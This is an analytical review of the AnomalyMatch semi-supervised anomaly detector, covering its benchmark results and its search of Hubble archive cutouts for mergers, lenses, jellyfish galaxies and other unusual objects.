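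The miniImageNet test and this one had similar setups. They began with five and six labelled anomalies respectively, and anomalies made up 1% and 1.5% of the images. Yet all of the top 100 images were anomalies in the miniImageNet test, compared with only 22 here. Rarity and scarce labels can't explain a gap that large. Pretraining on ImageNet probably explains part of it. The rest probably comes from the target, since hourglasses are a single kind of object, while "odd" covers mergers, rings, chance alignments and pictures with the wrong colours.

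### Where the volunteers draw the line

Gómez and colleagues offer another explanation, that the 90% cutoff causes many unusual galaxies to be counted as false alarms. A galaxy counts as nominal even if 88% of volunteers called it odd. Lochner and Bassett had made the same point about their own results, calling the cutoff pessimistic. Gómez and colleagues tried other cutoffs and counted the anomalies in the top 2,000. The last column is calculated from their counts.

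| Votes needed to count as odd | Anomalies to find | Found in top 2,000 | Share of anomalies found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 289 | 154 | 53% | 8% |
| 80% | 2,050 | 662 | 32% | 33% |
| 70% | 3,651 | 928 | 25% | 46% |

The paper emphasises the share of anomalies found, which falls as the cutoff loosens. Some of that fall is unavoidable, since the top 2,000 images can't include all 3,651 anomalies. Precision rises as the cutoff loosens, which supports the paper's explanation that many of the supposed false alarms were galaxies most volunteers had found odd. Even with the 70% cutoff, though, more than half of the top 2,000 were nominal.

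Gómez and colleagues also looked at the sharpest disagreements, 82 galaxies that AnomalyMatch scored above 0.95 although they fell short of the 90% cutoff. One was a polar ring galaxy, in which a ring of material circles over the poles of the main galaxy, and many others were overlapping galaxies. Some just had a star in front of them or speckles in the image. Gómez and colleagues suspect that AnomalyMatch detects faint signs of mergers that volunteers miss. That may be true of some of these galaxies, but showing it would require an independent classification.

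Conversely, AnomalyMatch gave scores below 0.2 to 112 galaxies that more than 90% of volunteers had called odd. These included the ring galaxies already mentioned, galaxies with two cores, and images with faulty colours. Missing a faulty image doesn't matter to an astronomer, although it counts as a miss in this test. Missing a galaxy with two cores matters more, because it may well be a late-stage merger. Gómez and colleagues reply that a real user would notice such mistakes and correct them during labelling, but users are least likely to see images with low scores.

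### The comparison with Astronomaly

To measure the galaxies for Astronomaly, Lochner and Bassett drew contours around each one at several brightness levels and fitted an ellipse to each contour. The contours of an ordinary galaxy fit neat ellipses, while those of a merger with a long tail do not. This gave 21 numbers per galaxy, which an isolation forest converted into a raw score.

The user scores some of the top galaxies from 0 (boring) to 5 (very interesting), and a second model predicts the user's score for all the rest. Astronomaly combines the prediction with the raw score:

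new score = *S* × tanh(δ − 1 + arctanh(*U*))

Here *S* is the raw score and *U* is the predicted interest, rescaled to run from 0.1 to 0.95. The term δ equals 1 for a galaxy identical to one the user has scored, and grows exponentially with distance from the nearest scored galaxy. A galaxy with a raw score of 0.80 and the lowest predicted interest gets a new score of 0.08 if it is identical to one the user found boring. Its new score is 0.76 if it is at the average distance from a scored galaxy, and almost 0.80 if it is farther away. The program therefore lowers the scores of galaxies like those the user has rejected, but still shows unusual galaxies unlike any the user has seen.

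Lochner and Bassett point out that their ellipses carry no colour information, so in this test Astronomaly would miss "green peas", a rare type of small green galaxy that Galaxy Zoo volunteers helped discover.

Gómez and colleagues compared AnomalyMatch's results with Astronomaly's curve, which they took from the published plot. AnomalyMatch started with 200 anomalies and 200 nominal images. It found fewer anomalies than Astronomaly at the top of the list but more of them lower down. Gómez and colleagues conclude that the two perform comparably.

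The test conditions were unequal and appear to favour AnomalyMatch. By the end, AnomalyMatch had 440 labels, at least 200 of them for random examples of the anomalies it had to find. Lochner and Bassett gave Astronomaly 200 labels, all for the galaxies that its isolation forest had ranked highest. Gómez and colleagues describe those 200 galaxies as anomalies, but Lochner and Bassett labelled them whether or not they were anomalous. AnomalyMatch also found only half as many anomalies in the top 1,000 when it started with six known anomalies, so Astronomaly would probably have done better in a comparison with few known examples.

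Astronomaly's labels, however, carried more detail, since they were the volunteers' vote shares converted to a scale from 0 to 5. Gómez and colleagues also point out that Lochner and Bassett published a single curve, with no measure of how much it varies between runs and no results for other cutoffs. A proper comparison would give both programs the same labels and repeat each run many times. More recently, Sreejith and Nichol (2026) compared active search tools in *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks*, but they left AnomalyMatch out because it learns directly from images.

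Lochner and Bassett found that the mergers Astronomaly missed tended to be galaxies with several cores, similar to the two-core galaxies that AnomalyMatch scored low. Because Astronomaly measures ellipses and AnomalyMatch works from pixels, the shared problem may come from the images themselves, or from the difficulty of telling a second core from an ordinary bright spot.

### Fewer labels and longer training

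Gómez and colleagues returned to miniImageNet to test how many labels AnomalyMatch needs. They varied the number of initial labels and kept the share of anomalies among them at 1%.

| Labels at start (anomaly / nominal) | Labels added per cycle | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision in top 0.1% | Precision in top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 99 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 59% | 42% |
| 5 / 495 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 100% | 70% |
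| 10 / 990 | 40 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 100% | 72% |

The AnomalyMatch paper describes the differences as limited and reports perfect precision in the top 0.1% for every setting. With one labelled anomaly, however, 38 of the 64 highest-scoring photographs were anomalies, a precision of 59%. AUPRC was less than half its value with five labelled anomalies. AUROC barely changed, which shows why it is a poor guide to the top of a ranked list.

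The rest of the table supports Gómez and colleagues' broader claim that the returns from adding labels diminish quickly. Doubling the initial labels from 500 to 1,000 changed very little. They also claim that scarce labels are not a major limitation in practice, but that does not follow. On miniImageNet the program needed more than one example, and on Galaxy Zoo it did far better with 200 than with six. Gómez and colleagues do call for more research on the minimum number.

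The results for training length also differ from the recommendation. AUPRC was 0.81 after 50 iterations per cycle, 0.76 after the recommended 100, and 0.73 after 250 or 500. In the caption to these results, Gómez and colleagues give the best range as 50 to 100, which fits these scores better.

The figures in both tests appear to come from single runs, so small differences are weak evidence. In the main miniImageNet test, AUPRC differed by 0.10 between guitars and printers, twice the difference between 50 and 100 iterations. The drop with one labelled anomaly is much too large to dismiss on these grounds, although a different example might have made it smaller.

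None of these tests isolates the effect of the unlabelled images, because Gómez and colleagues report no run in which the same network trained on the labelled images alone. The tests measure the performance of the whole program, so they don't show how much each part contributes.

### From 1% to an archive

Gómez and colleagues note that they tested only two levels of rarity, 1% and 25%, and that anomalies in real collections may be much rarer. Galaxy Zoo, at 1.5%, is close to the 1% level. In the top 1% of miniImageNet, AnomalyMatch caught 78% of the anomalies and wrongly flagged about 0.24% of the nominal photographs. If those rates held with only one anomaly in 10,000 images, precision would fall from 76% to roughly 3%.

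Inspecting less of the ranked list can raise precision, and O'Ryan and Gómez inspected only the top 5,000 cutouts, or 0.005% of the Hubble collection. The same fraction of miniImageNet is three photographs. All three would have been anomalies in every main run, but three photographs are too few to show whether the false-alarm rate would be harmless in 99.6 million images or would fill the top 5,000 with star fields.

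The Hubble search had one advantage over the tests with few labels, because its final training set contained 375 anomalies and 1,025 nominal images, all from the archive. The closest test by number of labels is the Galaxy Zoo run with 200 anomalies and 200 nominal images, in which about 40% of the top 100 galaxies were anomalies by the volunteers' strict standard.

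## How the Hubble archive was searched

O'Ryan and Gómez reused cutouts that O'Ryan, Merín and colleagues (2023) had made for *Harnessing the Hubble Space Telescope Archives*, which used a different neural network to look for merging galaxies. The 2023 team chose the camera, filter and frame size with mergers in mind, and those choices limited what AnomalyMatch could find.

### One camera and one filter

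Hubble's cameras take pictures through filters that each pass a limited range of wavelengths. O'Ryan and colleagues used only images taken with the Wide Field Channel of the Advanced Camera for Surveys (ACS) through its F814W filter, which passes near-infrared light. F814W had the most finished images, 9,527, compared with about 6,000 for the next most used filter. (O'Ryan and colleagues also give the number as 9,507, and O'Ryan and Gómez round it to 10,000.) Hubble's standard processing had already combined the separate exposures and removed the sky's glow and the marks left by cosmic rays.

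The team took object positions from the Hubble Source Catalogue because detecting every object in the images from scratch would have taken a lot of computing. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs Hubble's science operations, compiles the catalogue from tens of thousands of separate lists. According to STScI's *Hubble Source Catalog (Version 3) Frequently Asked Questions*, the compilers first add together the images that a camera took through different filters during one visit, which brings out fainter objects. A program then detects sources in the combined image, and the compilers look for each one in the separate filters. O'Ryan and colleagues kept the sources that fell inside one of the F814W images and were flagged as extended, meaning wider than the point of light a star makes.

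They did this on ESA Datalabs, without downloading the images. The usual astronomy software took about half a second to check whether an image contained a source, while a geometry package written mainly for maps took six millionths of a second. At one check for each of 126 million sources, the work would take about two years with the astronomy software and 13 minutes with the geometry package.

The figure of 126 million conflicts with the count by O'Ryan and Gómez, who describe the same cutouts but give a total of 99.6 million. The selection rules appear to be the same in both papers, and neither paper explains the missing 26 million. Some cutouts may have been lost when the collection was moved to its present storage, about 1,000 files of roughly 100,000 images each, but that is a guess. If cutouts went missing at random, the search lost less than a fifth of its objects, since many objects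 appear in more than one cutout, but if whole telescope images went missing, it lost everything in them.

### What a small grey square leaves out

Each cutout is 150 pixels on a side and covers 7.5 arcseconds of sky, about 1/240 of the width of the full Moon. It is a greyscale JPEG, a compressed format that discards some detail to save space.

AnomalyMatch searched single-filter images, which have no colour information. Colour helps astronomers tell a lensed arc from a spiral arm, because the arc is often bluer than the galaxy in front of it. But requiring colour would have made the search much smaller. Of the mergers that O'Ryan and colleagues catalogued from these images, only 6.1% had measurements in all three of the filters they used to make colour pictures.

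The filter also shows different things at different distances. The expansion of the universe stretches light on its way to us, multiplying its wavelength by 1 + *z*, where *z* is the redshift. Beyond a redshift of about 1, the light that F814W records left its galaxy as ultraviolet, which comes mostly from young stars. O'Ryan and colleagues warn that a tail of older stars pulled out in a collision can become invisible at these redshifts. A single galaxy with several clumps of young stars can also look like several galaxies colliding.

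Faint light also becomes harder to see when the software converts brightness measurements to shades of grey. It picks a darkest and a brightest level for each image and spaces the greys evenly between them. O'Ryan and colleagues widened this range by lowering the contrast setting from the default of 0.25 to 0.05. This keeps bright galaxies from turning into white blobs, but may leave a faint tail only a shade or two brighter than the sky. O'Ryan and Gómez acknowledge that the images were not made to show faint features and that they may therefore have missed jellyfish galaxies, which trail streams of gas as they move through a cluster of galaxies.

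Some objects appear too large to fit in the frame. At a redshift of 0.2, the frame spans about 80,000 light years, less than the width of the Milky Way's disc. At a redshift of 1, it spans nearly 200,000. The largest sources filled the whole frame and showed little detail, and AnomalyMatch gave them low scores. A strange galaxy could therefore score low because it is nearby, even though an identical one farther away would fit. This matters less when the strange part is inside the frame. Several mergers scored highly because a tail was visible, although much of the system lay outside the frame.

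### Shredded galaxies and blended stars

The Hubble Source Catalogue often splits one large object into several entries, a fault known as shredding. The detection program may treat a bright clump in a spiral arm as a separate source, and each entry then produces a cutout of the same galaxy centred on a different spot. O’Ryan and Gómez report that the largest sources appeared up to five times. Shredding was less common beyond a redshift of 0.2, where galaxies look smaller, though a minority still appeared up to three times.

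The network in the 2023 search gave a high score to any image with a merger in it, even if the merger was off-centre, so an ordinary galaxy beside a merger also scored highly and added another copy of the merger to the results. O'Ryan and colleagues found about 3.6 catalogue entries for every real object among that network's high-scoring sources.

The catalogue has a method for grouping detections of the same object, but O'Ryan and colleagues didn't use it because they worried that it would combine two colliding galaxies, or the two cores of a late merger, into one entry and lose the systems they were looking for. They removed duplicates after scoring instead, and O'Ryan and Gómez did the same.

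Even without shredding, the 99.6 million cutouts must show far fewer than 99.6 million different things, because a "source" in this catalogue is a detection in one filter on one occasion. Version 3 has 465 million sources but only 108 million objects, according to STScI's *Hubble Source Catalog Version 4 Frequently Asked Questions*. Nobody has published a count of how many different things the cutouts show. Some show nothing real, because the catalogue includes false detections around bright stars and along the spikes of light that the telescope adds to them.

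Others show only dense star fields in globular clusters, the Andromeda galaxy and the Magellanic Clouds. The catalogue records these fields as extended sources. This can happen because one of its measures, the concentration index, compares the light inside a small circle with the light inside a larger one. Most of a lone star's light falls inside the small circle, but in a crowded field, light from neighbouring stars spills into the larger circle and can make a star look extended.

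Star fields were already a known problem when O'Ryan and Gómez started. In an early trial in 2023, they received very high scores, and the team had to add 1,250 of them to the training images as examples of what to ignore.

### How much of the archive this was

O'Ryan and Gómez describe their work as the first systematic anomaly search of the "entire" Hubble Legacy Archive. ESA/Hubble also calls it the first systematic search of the archive for anomalies, and quotes O'Ryan as saying that Hubble's archival observations "now stretch back 35 years". That is correct for Hubble, which went into orbit in 1990, but the search covered a different period.

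Astronauts installed ACS in March 2002, so the cutouts contain nothing from Hubble's first twelve years. Much of what astronomers know about edge-on protoplanetary disks comes from images taken by an older camera, the Wide Field and Planetary Camera 2, and the cutouts don't include those images.

The end date is harder to establish because neither paper gives the version of the catalogue. Both cite *Version 1 of the Hubble Source Catalog* (Whitmore, Allam and colleagues, 2016), but that version had roughly 80 million detections from all cameras and filters, too few to supply 99.6 million cutouts from one filter. Version 3 came out in July 2018 and was still the newest when O'Ryan and colleagues submitted their paper in late 2022, so they almost certainly used it. Version 3 includes ACS data that were public by 1 October 2017, according to STScI's *Version 3.1 of the Hubble Source Catalog*.

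A later image could still have supplied the picture of a source that was already listed. But sources in any patch of sky that Hubble first observed after 2017 had no catalogue entry, and so no cutout. Astrobites' *1,339 of These Are Not Like the Others* says the search covered "over two decades of observations", which could be about right for the pictures, but the positions come from at most fifteen and a half years of observations.

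The selection is even narrower across cameras and filters. ACS supplied 21,135 of the 75,443 single-filter images behind version 3, or 28%, and F814W is only one of its filters. STScI had also left out about 30% of the images from the cameras that version 3 covers, for example because the target was moving or too many cosmic rays had hit the detector. In effect, the search covered nearly every catalogued extended source seen by one camera through its most used filter. That is a very large collection, but it leaves plenty of Hubble data for another search, including the observations added since. STScI's *Version 4 of the Hubble Source Catalog* (2026), released five months after the press announcements, has eight more years of data and 37% more ACS images.

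The images in version 3 of the archive are scattered across the sky and cover about 40 square degrees, a thousandth of the whole. Some patches have had far more exposure time than others, and many of the mergers found in 2023 lay in a few heavily observed survey fields. The number of anomalies found in these cutouts is therefore weak evidence of how common such objects are elsewhere.

### From three disks to 375 anomalies

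The original target was edge-on protoplanetary disks. The dust in such a disk blocks the young star's direct light and appears as a dark lane. Starlight scattered off the upper and lower surfaces makes a bright patch on each side of the lane, which gives the disk its hamburger or butterfly shape. Many of these stars also shoot out a jet at right angles to the disk.

O'Ryan and Gómez started with their three labelled disks and 128 nominal images. For the nominal images, they picked out single galaxies, star fields and image faults from randomly selected cutouts. All the other cutouts were available as unlabelled images.

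When mergers and lenses also rose to the top of the list, O'Ryan and Gómez kept them as anomalies, partly because they were interesting and partly because they were more likely than disks to appear in F814W images. At this stage they judged the objects by appearance alone, without looking them up. They also kept adding nominal images whenever an uninteresting shape or an unfamiliar image fault scored too high.

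| Labelled images | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 3 | 375 |
| of which mergers | 0 | 178 |
| of which gravitational lenses | 0 | 63 |
| Nominal | 128 | 1,025 |
| Total | 131 | 1,400 |

By the end, nearly half of the labelled anomalies were mergers. The final ranking was therefore based on resemblance to these 375 images, so it is unsurprising that about half of the final catalogue consists of mergers too. O'Ryan and Gómez accept that the search would probably have missed an anomaly whose shape was fundamentally different from anything in the training set. They also say that in future searches they would use the labelling rounds to remove mergers and concentrate on one kind of object.

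The search found no new disks, and the two in the final catalogue were already in the literature. O'Ryan and Gómez give two reasons. The known disks in the images were part of the training set, so they could not count as discoveries. Few disks appear in F814W images from ACS, since astronomers usually observe them at other wavelengths and many are too small for Hubble to show clearly. A disk is also unlikely to appear by chance in the background of another observation, and astronomers who point Hubble at one generally know that it is a disk.

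This is plausible. But in 2023, O'Ryan and colleagues listed nine edge-on disks that they had come across in the same kind of F814W cutout, seven of them without a published reference, and O'Ryan and Gómez do not mention what happened to those seven. They may have ranked below the top 5,000, or been among the 26 million missing sources, or O'Ryan may have changed his mind about what they were. Nine objects classified by eye are a poor basis for estimating recall, but they are the closest thing there is to a check on how well the search found its original target, and the result is not encouraging.

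### Machine time and human time

The final training run used the 1,400 labelled images and about 99,000 unlabelled ones, a thousandth of the collection. It took less than four hours on a graphics processor at ESA Datalabs. Gómez and colleagues point out that if the pool of unlabelled images is too large, the network rarely trains on most of them, so they contribute nothing.

At the program's default of 80 unlabelled images per iteration, one pass through 99,000 images takes about 1,240 iterations. The controlled tests used rounds of 100 iterations, and Gómez and colleagues warned that longer rounds led to overfitting. O'Ryan and Gómez do not give the number of iterations for the final run. That run may have been much longer than recommended, which would be less risky with 375 labelled anomalies than with five, or it may have used only part of the pool.

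Scoring all 99.6 million cutouts then took two and a half days without human intervention, at about 460 images a second. The main bottleneck was loading the images into memory, so faster storage would have helped more than a faster graphics processor.

The two and a half days given in the press releases cover only the scoring. They exclude making the cutouts, which O'Ryan and colleagues had done for the earlier project, and all of the human work. O'Ryan and Gómez do not report how long the labelling took or how many rounds they needed, and the time might be hard even for them to estimate because they were still developing the program. The number of labels grew by 1,269, which would take under two hours at five seconds each, but a user also looks at many images that are not worth labelling. Classifying the 1,339 final entries and looking them up in databases must have taken longer. At two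 minutes each, this would have taken about 45 hours, not much less than scoring the entire collection.

### What the scores mean

O'Ryan and Gómez examined the distribution of scores in five randomly chosen storage files, which held about 500,000 cutouts. Most scored close to 0. The many star fields scored lowest, ordinary galaxies became more common as the scores rose, and possible anomalies appeared near 1. In their preprint, they had called the distribution "highly bimodal", which would mean it had peaks near both 0 and 1. In the published article, they changed this to "highly skewed to nominal images", which fits the rarity of anomalies better.

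If scores are calibrated, then about 90% of the images that score 0.9 are anomalies. These scores are not, and the oversampling of labelled anomalies makes it easy to see why. Suppose that half of the training images are anomalies, that the scores are perfectly calibrated for that mixture, and that a fraction *p* of the archive is anomalous. For an image with score *s*, the odds that it is really an anomaly are then

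odds = *s* / (1 − *s*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

If one image in 10,000 is an anomaly, an image with a score of 0.99 has about a 1% probability of being one. An image needs a score of 0.9999 to have an even chance. The real network also learns from unlabelled images, nearly all of them nominal, so the formula is only a guide to the size of the effect.

The correction changes every score but not the order of the images, because a higher *s* always gives higher odds, so an uncalibrated score can still be good for ranking. Taking a fixed number of images from the top is a problem when the scores bunch together near 1, because the difference between the 5,000th image and the 5,001st may mean nothing. O'Ryan and Gómez do not give the score at which they cut the list.

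### Which pixels raised the score

A network could identify objects correctly by relying on irrelevant features. If most of the labelled lenses came from long exposures, for instance, it might learn to recognise the smooth background of those images. To check for this, O’Ryan and Gómez made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much it raised or lowered the score. They used a method called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Lundberg and Lee introduced it in 2017, basing it on a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players.

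An image might have two parts, an arc and a galaxy. Suppose the network's score is 0.1 with both parts hidden, 0.6 with only the arc showing, 0.2 with only the galaxy, and 0.9 with both. Revealing the arc first adds 0.5, and revealing it second adds 0.7, so its share is the average, 0.6. The galaxy adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is 0.2. The two shares add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.1 and 0.9. A cutout has 22,500 pixels, too many to try in every order, so the software estimates the shares.

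O'Ryan and Gómez show maps for five images. In a gravitational lens, the arc's pixels raised the score most, and the galaxy in front contributed little. In a merger, the pixels that raised the score most lay along the tidal features, the tails and distortions that gravity creates during a collision. In a protoplanetary disk, they traced the butterfly shape. In a star field, most pixels lowered the score.

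The remaining image was a false alarm, an ordinary spiral galaxy that scored high because of its bright core and one loosely wound arm. The arm stretched towards a small neighbour that may be a satellite galaxy, and it looked much like a tidal tail. The map helps to explain the mistake.

The map of the false alarm looks as sensible as the maps of the real anomalies, so a sensible map is no evidence that a classification is right. The maps show which pixels affected the score but not how the network used them. O'Ryan and Gómez conclude that AnomalyMatch bases its scores on the objects in an image and not on some other property, which seems fair for these five images. To support that conclusion for the whole archive, they could have blanked out the arcs and tails in a few hundred high-scoring cutouts and measured how far the scores fell.

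### From 5,000 cutouts to 1,339 entries

O'Ryan and Gómez looked up the coordinates of the 5,000 highest-scoring cutouts in the Hubble Source Catalogue and merged any that lay within 10 arcseconds of each other. This left 1,339 entries, averaging 3.7 cutouts each, close to the 3.6 catalogue entries per object in the 2023 search. These entries are therefore separate places on the sky, and they include the 163 that O'Ryan judged to be nominal.

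O'Ryan and Gómez call the 10-arcsecond margin for removing duplicates aggressive. In 2023, O'Ryan and colleagues started with 1.5 arcseconds and moved to 5 when they found that duplicates remained. The wider margin makes sense because two square cutouts 7.5 arcseconds wide can overlap at a corner when their centres are up to 10.6 arcseconds apart, so a 10-arcsecond rule catches almost every pair that could show the same object.

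The drawback is that two different anomalies close together become one entry. O'Ryan and Gómez thought this unlikely, and it would be if anomalies were scattered at random. If 1,339 objects were spread evenly over the 40 square degrees in version 3 of the catalogue, fewer than one pair would be expected within 10 arcseconds. F814W images cover less than that, but even a quarter of the area would give only about two pairs. However, jellyfish galaxies are found in clusters, and a massive cluster can bend the light of several background galaxies into arcs that lie side by side. The top 5,000 may therefore contain somewhat more than 1,339 distinct objects, with the extra ones mostly in crowded places like these.

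Some arcs are long enough to appear in cutouts more than 10 arcseconds apart. O'Ryan and Gómez therefore used ESASky, an online sky atlas with a wider view, to check that none of the 39 arcs in their catalogue was listed twice.

O'Ryan and Gómez took the top 5,000 cutouts before merging duplicates, which also limited how much the search could find, because duplicates filled nearly three quarters of those places. To get 5,000 separate objects, they would have had to go down to roughly the 18,700th cutout, assuming the same rate of duplication. That would have meant nearly four times as much classification by eye, with more false alarms towards the bottom. Shredding probably also favoured clumpy and disturbed galaxies, because an object with five cutouts has more chances to get a high score than an equally odd object with only one.

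### Are the training examples among the finds?

The 375 labelled anomalies came from the same archive that AnomalyMatch then scored, and O'Ryan and Gómez do not mention removing them. If they were left in, most should be in the top 5,000, because a network usually gives the anomalies it was trained on scores close to 1.

The number of lensed quasars suggests that the catalogue includes the training examples. A lensed quasar is the very bright core of a distant galaxy, seen as several points of light because a nearer galaxy bends its light along different paths. O'Ryan and Gómez write that AnomalyMatch gave one a high score early on, that they added it to the training set, and that they then found four more. Their results table lists five, so it seems to include the first. But the catalogue has only two disks, which a caption calls "further" disks, suggesting that the three in the original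 training set were left out.

The table below shows how much this could matter. The last column assumes that the catalogue includes every labelled anomaly of each kind and that O'Ryan classified them the same way both times.

| Kind | In the training set | In the final catalogue | Largest possible share from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | 178 | 629 | 28% |
| Gravitational lenses | 63 | 140 | 45% |
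| All anomalies | 375 | 1,176 | 32% |

Even at these upper limits, the training examples would still belong in a catalogue of what the project found. All but the first three were added to the training set during the search, mostly because an earlier version of the network had ranked them highly and a person had agreed. But they can't count as evidence that the final ranking works, because the network was trained on them. The number of anomalies that can count as evidence could be as low as 801.

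Separating the two groups completely would require comparing positions on the sky, not just removing the labelled images. O'Ryan and Gómez made sure that each object appeared only once in the training set, so any other cutouts of a shredded galaxy stayed in the unlabelled collection, where they would score nearly as high as the one used in training. The article prints the source numbers of the three original disks, so anyone can look for them in the catalogue. Checking for the other labelled objects would require the full list of labelled images, but the public data release, *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts from the Hubble Legacy* (2025), describes only the final catalogue and its pictures.

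## Merging galaxies, jellyfish galaxies and other objects identified by shape

O'Ryan classified each of the 1,339 entries by its shape and any publication he could find about it, and used ESASky to view the surrounding sky. When he found no publication, he compared the object with others on the list whose type was already known. In their data release, O'Ryan and Gómez therefore tell users to treat every unreferenced object as a candidate.

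The table leaves out gravitational lenses, protoplanetary disks and nominal images.

| Class | Found | Unreferenced | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | 629 | 417 | Chance pairs, clumpy galaxies |
| Odd galaxies | 164 | 104 | Ordinary irregular galaxies |
| Unclassified objects | 43 | 43 | Unknown |
| Overlapping galaxies | 39 | 13 | Mergers at an early stage |
| Jellyfish galaxies | 35 | 18 | Mergers with one tail |
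| "High redshift" galaxies | 28 | 21 | Small, faint galaxies nearby |
| Galaxies with a jet | 13 | 8 | Tidal tails, thin companions |
| Ring galaxies | 12 | 7 | Gravitational lenses |
| Clumpy galaxies | 11 | 6 | Mergers |
| Active nuclei | 8 | 4 | Stars in front of a galaxy |
| Collisional rings | 2 | 2 | Ordinary rings, lenses |
| Supernova hosts | 2 | 0 | Stars in front of a galaxy |
| Submillimetre galaxy | 1 | 0 | Any faint galaxy |

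### Mergers

A galaxy's gravity pulls harder on the near side of a neighbour than on the far side. When two galaxies pass close together, this difference stretches their discs and throws out stars and gas. *Mergers of galaxies* (Kaviraj, 2025) describes the forms this tidal debris takes. A bridge of stars may link the two galaxies before they combine. Tails come from the outskirts of the larger galaxy, while streams are the remains of the smaller one. If the smaller galaxy falls almost straight in, its stars swing back and forth through the centre and pile up where they turn round. This produces sharp-edged shells that can last several billion years.

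O'Ryan and Gómez define a merger as two or more galaxies at about the same distance that show signs of interacting gravitationally. Distances can't be measured from a single image, so O'Ryan relied on tidal features. The class covers every stage of merging, and some of the 629 entries show one badly disturbed galaxy with no visible partner.

In practice the rule favours late stages of a merger. Two galaxies on their first approach have not stretched each other yet, so the rule misses them. After they have passed each other once, they may have long tails and badly distorted discs. The rule also favours bright debris, because tidal features usually supply only a few per cent of a system's light. Kaviraj compares images of the same galaxies at two exposure depths. The features are almost invisible in the ordinary survey images and obvious in images that reach objects about six times fainter.

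Chance pairs are the usual contaminant in merger catalogues. Astronomers weed them out by comparing redshifts, which show how fast each galaxy is receding. According to Kaviraj, about 90% of pairs that appear less than 65,000 to 100,000 light years apart, and whose speeds differ by less than about 500 kilometres a second, will merge within roughly a billion years. O'Ryan had no speeds to compare, but requiring tidal features is a reasonable substitute, since a galaxy far in the background can't pull a tail out of one in the foreground.

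A galaxy's neighbour along the line of sight can look like a tail. *Galaxy Mergers in UNIONS* (2026) examines galaxies that a neural network wrongly labelled as completed mergers. Many had such a neighbour, which could pass for an elongated feature, or lay in crowded surroundings. A person looking at a small grey cutout could easily make the same mistake.

Two of the pictures released in January 2026 show an easy case and a hard one. The easy one, in the constellation Eridanus, appears in ESA/Hubble's *An anomaly from Hubble's archive* (2026), a set of captioned images. A bluish galaxy with a bright centre stretches out into a long, curled bar, and one end of the bar hooks around a reddish galaxy. Other distorted galaxies lie nearby. ESA/Hubble expects the group to settle eventually into a single galaxy, most likely an elliptical. (The colours come from combining F814W with a second filter.)

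The object in Pictor is hard to classify. The image shows an oval galaxy with a pale gold glow, a thin beam of light along its whole length, and a small arc with a bright spot just below its core. ESA/Hubble titles the picture "Merging galaxies 1", but adds that the arc could be either the second galaxy in the merger or a lensed image of something much farther away. NASA describes an edge-on spiral with a small spiral in the background. The caption in CERN Courier, printed with O'Ryan and Gómez's own article, calls the object a gravitational lens. These descriptions differ mostly in how far away they place the arc. If the arc has the same redshift as the large galaxy, a merger is the natural explanation. If its redshift is higher, it is a background galaxy, lensed or not.

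### What more mergers would help to measure

One use for a merger catalogue is to work out how often galaxies merge. *Analysing the prevalence of tidal features in HSC-SSP using self-supervised representation learning* (2025) makes a rough estimate of this kind from images taken with the Subaru telescope in Hawaii:

mergers per galaxy per billion years = *f* / *t*

Here *f* is the fraction of galaxies with tidal features and *t* is how long the features stay visible, which the paper assumes is three billion years. If 6% of galaxies had them, the rate would be 0.06 / 3 = 0.02 per billion years. A more careful version would let *t* vary with a galaxy's mass and surroundings, since both affect how long the features last.

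The Hubble catalogue can't be used to calculate *f*, because nobody knows how many different galaxies the cutouts show or how many mergers the search missed. Its mergers also can't simply be pooled with those from a survey of close pairs. *Deep Extragalactic VIsible Legacy Survey (DEVILS)* (2026) finds a higher fraction of mergers by shape than by counting pairs, and attributes the difference to the two methods detecting different stages of a merger. The pairs in that comparison, less than about 90,000 light years apart, stay identifiable for 0.6 to 1 billion years, and disturbed shapes appear to last longer.

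The 417 unreferenced mergers are more useful for studying how mergers differ. A merger's effect on a galaxy depends on the masses of the two galaxies, their orbit and the amount of gas, so astronomers need enough examples to separate these factors. But existing samples already include a few thousand systems, so 417 is a modest addition.

### Overlapping galaxies

Two galaxies at very different distances can line up so that their discs overlap on the sky. O'Ryan gave these pairs their own class if the discs showed little distortion. The farther galaxy lights the nearer one from behind, so astronomers can detect dust in the nearer galaxy by the light it blocks. This works at any dust temperature, whereas the dust's own glow depends on how warm it is. The largest sample, from Galaxy Zoo 2, has about 2,000 pairs.

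Some of the 39 could be early mergers that the merger rule would not have identified. Two galaxies on a first approach still have neat discs, so if one lies partly in front of the other, they look the same as two galaxies that are far apart and only appear to overlap. Redshifts would again distinguish the two cases.

### Jellyfish galaxies

Thin, hot gas fills the space between the galaxies in a cluster. A galaxy falling through this gas meets a headwind, whose pressure is proportional to the density of the gas and the square of the galaxy's speed. If the pressure overcomes the gravity holding the galaxy's own gas, that gas streams away in a tail. Bellhouse, Jaffé and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fishing for Jellyfish Galaxies* that the stars stay in place because they are too dense for the wind to affect. New stars form in clumps along the tail, which gives the galaxy its tentacles. The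 galaxy as a whole forms stars faster for a while, but stops if it loses all its gas.

A lone tail could also come from a merger whose other member is hidden or outside the frame. O’Ryan and Gómez saw many galaxies with long tails or large reservoirs of gas around them, but counted one as a jellyfish only if it was in a cluster and had a bow shock, a compressed front edge facing the direction of travel. F814W mainly records starlight, so what O'Ryan saw was probably the bright rim of young stars that the compression produces and not the shock itself. He found 35 that met both conditions. (The data release lists 37.)

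The cluster requirement is well founded. Bellhouse and colleagues cite earlier studies of candidates that experts had picked by eye, in which about 10% of those in clusters were really mergers and about 70% of those outside clusters owed their shape to something other than stripping. But a galaxy that appears to be in a cluster may lie in front of it or behind it, and O'Ryan and Gómez do not report redshifts that would rule this out.

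Another check is whether the stars are disturbed. A close encounter should distort the disc of stars, because gravity pulls on both stars and gas, while the wind in a cluster moves only the gas. Roberts, Balogh and colleagues (2025), in *JWST Reveals a Likely Jellyfish Galaxy at z = 1.156*, applied this check to a distant galaxy observed with the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST). Its disc of stars is symmetrical, but a string of star-forming knots trails to the south. The team also reports a tail of ionised gas, but calls the galaxy only a "likely" jellyfish.

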